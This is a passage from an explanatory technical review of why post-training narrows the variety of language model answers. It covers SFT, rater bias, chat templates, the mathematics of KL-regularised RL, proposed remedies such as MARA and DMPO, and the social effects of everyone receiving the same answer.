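| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity came at SFT. The Instruct line's developers started from the Think model after SFT, when its diversity was already down to 38%, rather than from the base model. Fine-tuning on the broader data then raised diversity to 62%, and DPO removed most of that gain. Someone who looked only at the Instruct line's own training would have blamed DPO for the narrowing.

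DPO had much less effect on the Think line, probably because little variety was left to remove. If the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair are both close to what the model would say anyway, training it to prefer one changes little.

The two lines also differ in their starting points and in whether they learned to write out their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But it does show that the same method can remove very different amounts of variety from different models.

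The results also depend on the task and measure. Three of these studies include Tülu 3 8B, so we can compare them on a single model. In the training stages after SFT, its one-word answers moved slightly away from the other assistants' favourites, while its random numbers became more concentrated. Fortier and colleagues found that its answers to Jiang and colleagues' open-ended queries became slightly more alike. In all three studies, the later stages had a small effect compared with SFT, but the direction of the effect differed.

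Studies also differ in whether they include the base model. Fortier and colleagues left it out of their stage-by-stage comparison because it needs special prompts to give coherent answers. They could therefore show that answers were already very similar after SFT, but not how much of that similarity came from SFT. Karouzos and colleagues included the base model, so its mistakes counted towards its diversity.

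When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, the size of the drop in diversity depended on the task. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. On one programming test, less than 10% remained, so most of the lost variety there had come from programs that didn't work. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

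Post-training made stories less varied, even though fiction has no wrong answers to remove. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the post-trained models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so readers who saw only one story each would have been better off with a post-trained model.

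All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. No comparable checkpoints exist for Claude, GPT or Gemini, so we can only infer that their answers narrowed in the same way.

### One example answer per prompt

In SFT, a training example usually pairs a prompt with one answer. If the prompt asks for a film and the example answer is *Paddington 2*, training raises the probability of *Paddington 2*. The loss for that example is

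loss = −log π(*y*\* | *x*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*\* is the example answer and π is the probability the model gives it. No other film appears in the formula. Since probabilities add up to one, raising one answer's probability means lowering others', including those of equally valid answers.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, argue that this causes collapse. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on competition maths problems and measured the entropy of its final answers, which is higher when repeated attempts disagree more. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced entropy from 2.45 to 0.85, while reinforcement learning (RL) reduced it only to 1.35. The two methods reached nearly the same accuracy (62.4% and 63.5%), but with 100 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 66% of the problems at least once and the RL model solved 74%.

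The entropy figures show that SFT made the model concentrate more on one answer, whether right or wrong. They don't show that SFT suppressed other valid answers, because each of these problems has only one correct final answer. Overtraining probably contributed. The model's loss on problems outside the training set was lowest after 1,000 steps of SFT and had more than doubled by step 5,000, while its loss on the training examples kept falling.

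Giving one answer per prompt does not have to cause collapse. If a training set contains thousands of requests for a film, each answered with a different person's suggestion, the model can lower its total loss by learning the whole spread of suggestions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse. A model can be less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data, and fine-tuning can correct either error. The Instruct line's recovery from 38% to 62% fits this result. The more likely cause of collapse is a narrow set of answers across the whole training set.

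### Raters' preference for familiar text

The people who judge answers may reward the familiar ones. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting method it also proposes, call the resulting tendency typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer as

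reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise

The base model's probability measures how typical the text is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that raters judged the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

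Even a small bias can matter when nothing else separates the answers. Under the standard RLHF objective, if α equals the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting model, perfect training squares the starting probabilities of equally good answers and rescales them. A model that initially answered "oak" 60% of the time and "maple" 25%, as in the earlier temperature example, would answer "oak" 83% of the time after training.

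The test is weakened by the fact that equally correct answers can differ in other ways. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organized, and a rater who calls it more helpful for that reason isn't biased. The estimate of α therefore probably reflects both a preference for familiar answers and real differences in quality.

Timing is a bigger problem for Zhang and colleagues' claim that typicality bias plays a central role. OLMo and Tülu are not trained on preference judgements until DPO, after most of the narrowing has happened. The bias could act earlier if developers use ratings to choose their SFT examples, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. The bias also fits the finding that assistants favour what their base models favoured, because rewarding typical text would produce that pattern.

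### Scoring answers that people rate equally

RLHF relies on a reward model's scores, and many developers also use a general language model as a judge. If either gives different scores to answers that people like equally, training will push the assistant towards the higher-scoring one for no good reason.

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements to see how well such scores match people's. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses, giving 12,500 comparisons. Existing datasets often have about three judgements per item, too few to distinguish a mediocre answer from one that half the raters love and half dislike.

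People often disagreed about which of two responses was better. The researchers then compared average human ratings with scores from 6 reward models and 4 AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses. All three measures matched the human ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

Some of this drop is expected for purely statistical reasons. When all the responses have nearly the same average rating, chance differences between raters make up more of the remaining variation, so even a good scorer would correlate less well with people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues also did not train an assistant on the scores, so their results show that the scorers are least reliable where several answers are equally good, but not how much narrowing this causes.

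### The chat format

Software wraps each message to an assistant in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model sees this pattern in every example during post-training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template narrows the answers. They gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks that included finishing stories and inventing news.

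Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. In one story task, removing the template doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers asked for 1,024 random news headlines, the template produced mostly science stories, while the plain instruction also produced sport, health and politics.

Replacing the markers with meaningless ones made answers only slightly more varied. Even with the plain words "user" and "assistant" as markers, answers were less varied than with the bare instruction. The models seem to recognize the layout of a conversation and respond as they learned to in training. One of the five models was a Tülu 3 checkpoint that had been through SFT but not preference tuning, and it showed the effect too.

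The diversity scores included every output, good or bad. Without the template, a model may continue the instruction instead of following it, which would look like extra variety. Still, the result fits with Fortier and colleagues' finding that suitable prompts could make base models converge much as assistants do, without any post-training.

When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without written reasoning, the final answers remained just as uniform on nearly every task, although accuracy fell on the harder ones. Stories became slightly more varied. Parikh found a clearer difference in one-word answers, which were less conventional with reasoning off, but Parikh tested other models and scored their answers against what other assistants say.

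### Training on text written by models

Much post-training data now comes from other models, which could narrow answers because a model trained to imitate a few repetitive teachers will become repetitive too. The Think line lost the most diversity at SFT, after training on data from just two teachers. Models also wrote part of the Instruct data, but that data came from more sources and restored some variety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using many different teachers, though they did not test the effect of the number of teachers separately.

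A model's answers can also narrow when it learns from itself. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and a checker identifies the correct ones. A copy of the model is then given one correct attempt and scores the others word by word. Attempts that resemble the given one score higher, and because it is usually a common kind of solution, training makes common solutions even more common.

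The researchers demonstrated this with a simple simulation of 100 possible actions, in which two separate groups of 25 actions earned the same reward. The self-taught model ended up choosing only from the group it had slightly favoured at the start, however strongly they penalized it for moving away from its starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning with any such penalty kept both groups.

If developers train on one another's outputs, the same process could make their assistants give the same answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, along with shared training data, but they could not test it because companies don't disclose what they train on.

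OLMo's data is public, so Parikh could search it for "serendipity". The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of these teach the model to use software tools, including a made-up one that returns a random word. That tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. The model may have learned it from these examples, but the link is only a correlation. Parikh proposes training an open base model with and without them to test this.

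## Does the training objective itself favour a single answer?

Narrow training data and raters' taste for familiar text can make an assistant repeat itself. But reinforcement learning can favour a single answer even when the data are good and the rewards are accurate. To see why, we can work out the target distribution, which is the probability a model would give each answer if training succeeded perfectly.

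### Maximizing reward alone

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise the average score that a reward function gives its answers:

average reward = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*)

Here *y* is a possible answer, π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives it, and *r*(*y*) is its reward. The sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose the reward function scores a suggestion of *Alien* at 0.81 and *Paddington 2* at 0.80. A model that suggests each film half the time averages 0.805, while one that always suggests *Alien* averages 0.81. However small the gap, the model that maximises reward gives only the top-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that even a reward function that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it.

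If several answers tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same average. The objective then has no preference for a single answer, but it doesn't protect variety either, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a simplified model of training. For two answers *i* and *j*, they found that

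rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

where *p* is an answer's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward.

Because the formula multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability, common answers get larger updates. Suppose a model asked for a tree says "oak" 50% of the time, "birch" 10%, and something that isn't a tree 40%. If any tree earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.6, and both trees have an advantage of 0.4. The update is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for oak and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for birch, so oak's lead over birch grows even though birch is just as good.

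In Sinha and colleagues' formula, the drift slows as the model stops giving wrong answers, because its average reward approaches 1 and both advantages approach zero. The drift stops if every answer the model gives earns the same reward. The formula therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal.

### Adding a penalty for change

Developers usually add a KL penalty (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which charges the model for moving away from a reference model. The reference is normally the same model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

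objective = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

where π₀(*y*) is the reference model's probability of answer *y*, and log is the natural logarithm. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, written KL(π ‖ π₀). It is zero if they give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The distribution that maximizes this objective is

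target(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Each answer's probability is its reference probability π₀(*y*) multiplied by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), which grows exponentially with the reward *r*(*y*), and divided by *Z*. *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, so the probabilities add up to one. Distributions of this form are called Gibbs distributions.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Rearranging the definition of the target gives *r*(*y*) = β log [*Z* × target(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, π₀ cancels, leaving

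objective = β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The divergence is zero when the model matches the target and positive otherwise, so the target is the unique best solution. DPO is derived from the same objective, so in theory it has the same target.

For example, suppose the reference model answers "oak" 60% of the time, "maple" 30% and "rose" 10%. The reward is 1 for either tree and 0 for the rose, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each tree's probability by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the rose's by 1, then rescaling, gives a target of 65.7% oak, 32.8% maple and 1.5% rose. This target scores 0.95 on the objective. Always answering "oak" would score only 0.74, because the penalty for dropping "maple" outweighs the benefit of never saying "rose".

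Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a belief given evidence. The reference model's probabilities are the prior (initial belief), the factor exp(*r*(*y*)/β) acts as the evidence, and the target is the posterior (revised belief). A large β makes the evidence weak. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update, whereas training with a very weak penalty treats the reward almost as certain truth.

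On this view, developers have to choose a target and then find a way to reach it, and either step can go wrong. The exponential formula is one option for the target. Korbak and colleagues note that if a requirement is pass or fail, the target can instead exclude every answer that fails and leave the others in their original proportions. In the tree example, that would give 67% oak and 33% maple.

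*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves some probability on every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the probability left on an answer can be so small that nobody would ever see that answer.

### Comparing two answers

*Z* is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

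target(*a*)/target(*b*) = [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] × exp[(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β]

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set.

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the reference model. An answer that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely in the target, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that is equally good. Equal rewards are common in training on maths and programming, where an automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward.

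When two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer exp(100) times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times, and a gap of 0.005 makes it about 150 times as likely. Reward models are least reliable when answers are similar in quality, so a gap as small as 0.005 may be just a scoring error.

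These figures depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the target unchanged, so a β of 0.001 is weak only if the rewards differ by much more than 0.001.

Often the answers differ in both reward and starting probability. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer earned 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1.0. The logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, which made the common answer about 6.7 times as likely at the start. The two become equally likely in the target when

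β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The table shows what the target looks like on either side of that value.

| β | Favoured answer in the target | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the common one | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | the common one | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | neither | equal |
| 0.10 | the higher-scoring one | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | the higher-scoring one | about 11 billion to 1 |

β must lie between about 0.10 and 0.21 for neither answer to be more than twice as likely as the other. Another pair of answers would have a different range, so a developer can't expect one β to balance all the good answers to a prompt, let alone the answers to millions of prompts.

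### How small majorities become near-certainties

The same formula can turn a slight difference in popularity into near-unanimity. Reward models usually learn from people's comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

share of people who prefer A to B = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

If 55% of raters prefer film A to film B, A's reward must exceed B's by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the reference model suggests the films equally often, the target gives A and B in the ratio (55/45) raised to the power 1/β.

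| β | How often the target gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At a β of 1, the assistant would suggest the films in proportion to how many raters preferred them. At a β of 0.05, it would suggest A about 55 times as often as B, although nearly half the raters preferred B.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so collecting more ratings would not prevent it. Setting β to 1 isn't a general solution either, because the target also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model produced B three times as often as A, the target at a β of 1 would give A only 29% of the time, even though most people prefer it.

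They solve this by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers. With the right bonus, the target becomes proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)), and the reference model no longer appears in the formula. The practical version is limited to responses that resemble natural language, because otherwise only the reward would keep out gibberish.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, measuring the divergence between each model's answers and the preferences implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with the new method for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. The method brought the answers closer to those preferences, as intended, but the remaining divergence is large.

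The goal of matching the population's preferences is itself open to question, because choosing at random pleases fewer people, just as it produces fewer correct answers when only one answer is correct. If 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B, but the assistant can't tell who prefers which, always suggesting A pleases 55% of them, while suggesting each answer in proportion to its popularity pleases only 50.5%. But matching gives everyone who prefers B some chance of getting it.

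Averaging preferences also hides differences between users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' feedback would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would slightly help the majority but badly hurt the students who need them.

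If 80% of users prefer the other content and both options have equal reference probabilities, a β of 0.05 makes the other content about a trillion times as likely as the grant information. The comparisons record how many people prefer each answer but not how much the choice matters to them.

With more than two answers, the reward model doesn't always give the majority's choice the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 55% of raters rank three films A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 45% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, averaging 72.5%. B therefore gets the highest reward even though most raters rank A first, and with a small β, the assistant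 would almost never answer A.

Developers often stop training before the model reaches its target, which limits these effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had moved a set distance from the reference model. But Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can't fully remove the bias, because training still moves the model toward a biased target.

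### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, and many researchers blame diversity collapse on using it in the wrong direction. For a model π and a target distribution, the two directions are

reverse KL = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*)/target(*y*)]

forward KL = Σ target(*y*) log [target(*y*)/π(*y*)]

Suppose the target is to answer "oak" and "birch" half the time each, but the model answers "oak" 99% of the time and "birch" 1%. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the model drops "birch" entirely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. People therefore describe minimizing forward KL as covering all the modes (here, separate groups of good answers) and minimizing reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one.

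GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, so the curve has to cover one peak well or both badly. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks. The KL divergence in either direction reaches zero only when the model matches the target exactly, so with perfect training the direction makes no difference.

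The penalty also compares the model with the reference model, not with the target. Training with a reverse KL penalty does minimize the reverse KL to the Gibbs target, as the derivation above showed. But training with a forward KL penalty doesn't minimize the forward KL to that target. It has a different target altogether:

target(*y*) = β π₀(*y*) / (Λ − *r*(*y*))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers have equal rewards, this formula also preserves their original ratio, so 15 to 1 remains 15 to 1. If they start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a β of 0.001 makes the better one about 200 times as likely. That is far less extreme than exp(100), but few users would notice the difference.

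According to the preprint, variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities rather than on the type of KL divergence. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), gives the type a larger role because the type determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimizes. It still concludes that, under common settings, both types tend to concentrate probability on one group of high-reward answers.

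Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the choice of divergence. In *The Choice of Divergence*, they call it a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse in models trained on automatically checked answers. The two positions are partly compatible. Two penalties can both concentrate probability but to different degrees, as the ratios of 200 and exp(100) show. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so the direction of the divergence can affect what the model loses during training.

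Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL from the training data to the model, which makes the model cover the answers in that data. Yet most of the narrowing in the OLMo models happened at this stage. Forward KL doesn't help with answers that are missing from the data.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one. When the two don't overlap and training uses only examples of the new behaviour, the forward KL includes the term log [1/(1 − *w*)], where *w* is the probability left on the old behaviour. This term shrinks as *w* falls, so training removes the old behaviour completely. If 20% of the examples show the old behaviour, it ends up with a probability of 20%.

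In the same model, minimizing reverse KL preserved both behaviours, despite its reputation for favouring a single mode. However, the researchers used a target containing both behaviours for reverse KL, and only new examples for forward KL. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the target matters than that either direction is better.

### Objectives that aim for a spread

If the training target causes the problem, developers can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which makes all sufficiently good answers equally likely. Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which compares answers within small groups. Other methods keep the original target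 and change the data or the prompt, or add an explicit reward for being different.

The table shows what each would favour in a simple case. The reference model answers "oak", "birch" or "bamboo" when asked for a tree. Oak and birch earn a reward of 1, and bamboo, which is a grass, earns 0.5 for being close. Both β and the equivalent setting in DMPO are 0.1.

| | Oak | Birch | Bamboo |
|---|---|---|---|
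| Reference model | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Ordinary reward with a KL penalty | 93% | 6% | under 1% |
| MARA, counting rewards of 0.75 or more as good | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| MARA, counting rewards of 0.5 or more as good | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| DMPO's matching term, in a group with one of each | 50% | 50% | under 1% |

All three methods make birch more likely than it is under the ordinary objective, which leaves it 15 times less likely than oak. They differ in how they treat bamboo, and MARA's result depends entirely on the threshold the developer sets for a good answer.

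### Mode-anchored rewards

MARA leaves rewards below a threshold τ unchanged. For answers at or above it, the new reward is

new reward = *r*(*z*) + β [log π₀(*z*) − log π₀(*y*)]

where *z* is the "anchor", the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. The rarer an answer is in the reference model, the larger its bonus. With a β of 0.1, an answer 15 times rarer than the anchor gets 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27 extra. That is exactly enough to cancel the anchor's head start in the Gibbs formula.

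GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and got the format right just as reliably.

The ordinary runs narrowed more than the target formula predicts. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but equal rewards should have preserved 1's original lead rather than eliminating 2. The training process must have contributed, perhaps through the larger updates for common answers that Sinha and colleagues describe.

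They also trained a smaller Qwen model on real chat requests, using a reward model's scores. For comparison, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. They tested the models on separate prompts with a different reward model.

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
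|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The gain in variety is uncertain, because the counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25. An embedding-based measure showed no improvement over GRPO, and every trained model scored below the untrained one. In a third experiment, on designing drug molecules, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method at the lower of two quality thresholds, but the molecules were not consistently more varied in structure.

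For chat requests, nobody knows in advance what score counts as good, so the researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. This always labels some answers good, even if the whole batch is poor. MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, and its bonus for rare answers can go to an odd answer that the reward model has mistakenly scored highly.

It also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, not ideas. If a model can express "time is a river" in 100 good ways and "time is a thief" in five, and each text is equally likely, the river metaphor will appear 20 times as often as the thief metaphor on average.

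### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the probability that the model currently gives that answer:

new reward = *r*(*o*)/*p*(*o*)

Here *o* is an outcome, which can include many texts that give the same answer. The division cancels the advantage that common answers get during training. Without a KL penalty, the model can settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely.

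The method estimates *p*(*o*) from the group of answers that GRPO samples. If 12 of 16 answers are "oak" and four are "birch", and each answer earns a reward of 1, the scaled reward is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each oak and 1/0.25 = 4 for each birch. A minimum value for the estimate stops very rare answers from getting very large rewards.

In a small grid puzzle, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only seven to the other. If every route were equally likely, the first destination would be reached 83% of the time. A model trained with GRPO reached it almost every time, even with an entropy bonus, while one trained with inverse probability scaling reached the two destinations at similar rates.

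The largest gains came on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems, each with a known list of valid answers. The researchers measured what share of the list a trained model could find in a fixed number of attempts. Inverse probability scaling raised that share from 16% to 44% on problems about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% on finding logical rules that fit biological observations.

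The method was sensitive to its settings, though. On the cause-and-effect problems, its results ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the minimum probability, and larger groups did not reliably help. On one drug-molecule task, it found 7,371 high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for the standard method. That is a larger gain than MARA's on a task of the same name, but the standard method's results differed between the two papers, so the comparison is unreliable.

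Outcomes are easy to count when the answers are trees, but almost every story in a group is different, so a developer would have to decide which stories count as the same. Rewards also have to make sense as proportions. In the table, bamboo gets 20% because it is half right. If a prompt has thousands of poor answers that each get a small reward, together they could outweigh the good ones. The researchers note that the method doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning algorithms that rely on a separate model to predict rewards.

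### Matching within a group

DMPO gives each of the *G* answers sampled for a prompt a target share based on its reward:

target share = exp(*r*ᵢ/α) / Σ exp(*r*ⱼ/α)

where the sum runs over the group and α plays a role similar to β. It then calculates the model's own share for each answer in the same way, replacing *r*/α with the answer's average log-probability per token. Averaging stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. Training adds the following penalty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the ordinary GRPO loss:

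matching loss = (1/*G*) Σ (target share − model's share)²

Li and colleagues attribute collapse to reverse KL and present this loss as an approximation to forward KL. They use squared differences because forward KL can produce very large updates when the model gives an answer almost no probability. But those updates would also force the model to restore an answer it has almost stopped giving, and squared differences remove much of that pressure. The loss does nothing to restore an answer that never appears in a sampled group.

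Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also weakens the match. Suppose two 100-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.52. DMPO gives them nearly equal shares, 50.5% and 49.5%. But their full log-probabilities are −50 and −52, so the model is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to give the first answer as the second.

The researchers tested DMPO on problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. Their main measure compares the quality of each solution with that of a near-optimal one. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 38.4%. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0% and performance on other kinds of task by 2.3%.

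Better solutions suggest that the model kept exploring for longer, but these scores don't measure how varied its answers are. Shorter routes are also objectively better, so the results are weak evidence of how DMPO would handle a request for a film recommendation, where the reward would have to come from people who disagree.

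## Does it matter if everyone gets the same answer?

A person who asks for a film recommendation and gets a good one has little reason to care what anyone else got. But problems can arise when many people act on the same suggestion.

Suppose 100 people in a small town ask an assistant where to have lunch. The town has five equally good cafés with 30 seats each. If the assistant sends everyone to the same café, 70 people don't get a seat, even though the other cafés have 120 empty ones. If it sends 20 people to each café, everyone gets a seat. Each recommendation is valid in both cases, so someone who judged them one at a time would miss the problem.

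If the assistant picks a café at random for each person, with equal chances, everyone gets a seat about 97% of the time, even if it doesn't keep track of where it has sent people. An assistant that varies its answers but picks one café clearly more often than the others does much worse.

| How the assistant recommends a café | People who get a seat |
|---|---|
| The same café for everyone | 30 |
| A favourite for 60 people, the others for 25, 10, 3 and 2 | 70 |
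| A random café for each person, with equal chances | usually all 100 |
| Exactly 20 people to each café | 100 |

Fixed defaults would also work if the town used five assistants in equal numbers and each recommended a different café. But the census of one-word answers found that assistants from different developers tend to favour the same answers.

Whether it matters that everyone gets the same answer depends on what people do with it. If a million people ask for an example of a tree and all hear "oak", nobody loses anything. A café can fill up if an assistant recommends it to everyone, but any number of people can stream the same film, and some will enjoy talking about it afterwards. Any number of children can share a name too, though parents may regret choosing one that three other children in the class have. Sometimes people need the same answer. If two friends lose each other at a railway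 station and each asks an assistant where to wait, they will meet only if it sends them to the same place.

### People who take ideas from AI

Stories are a harder case, because AI can improve each person's story while making all of them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work without AI, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Of the writers offered ideas, 88% asked for at least one. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers could use AI.

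Access to one idea raised the ratings for novelty by 5.4% and for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable a story was) by 3.7%. Access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. Access to five ideas made the lowest scorers' stories up to 22.6% more enjoyable to readers.

The researchers also measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. The stories written with AI available were also about 4 points closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stuck to the starting points it gave them.

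Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which people each do what is best for themselves and leave the group worse off. Whether readers are worse off depends on how many stories they read. Someone who reads one story gets a slightly better one, while an editor who reads a hundred gets better stories but less variety among them. The experiment didn't test whether an editor would mind this.

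The way the experiment supplied ideas may have caused some of the similarity. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends the experiment with 300 plots that the AI generated using ten different personas, and concludes that varied personas can reduce the convergence.

To find out how general the effect is, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would score higher for similarity than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if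 there were no effect.

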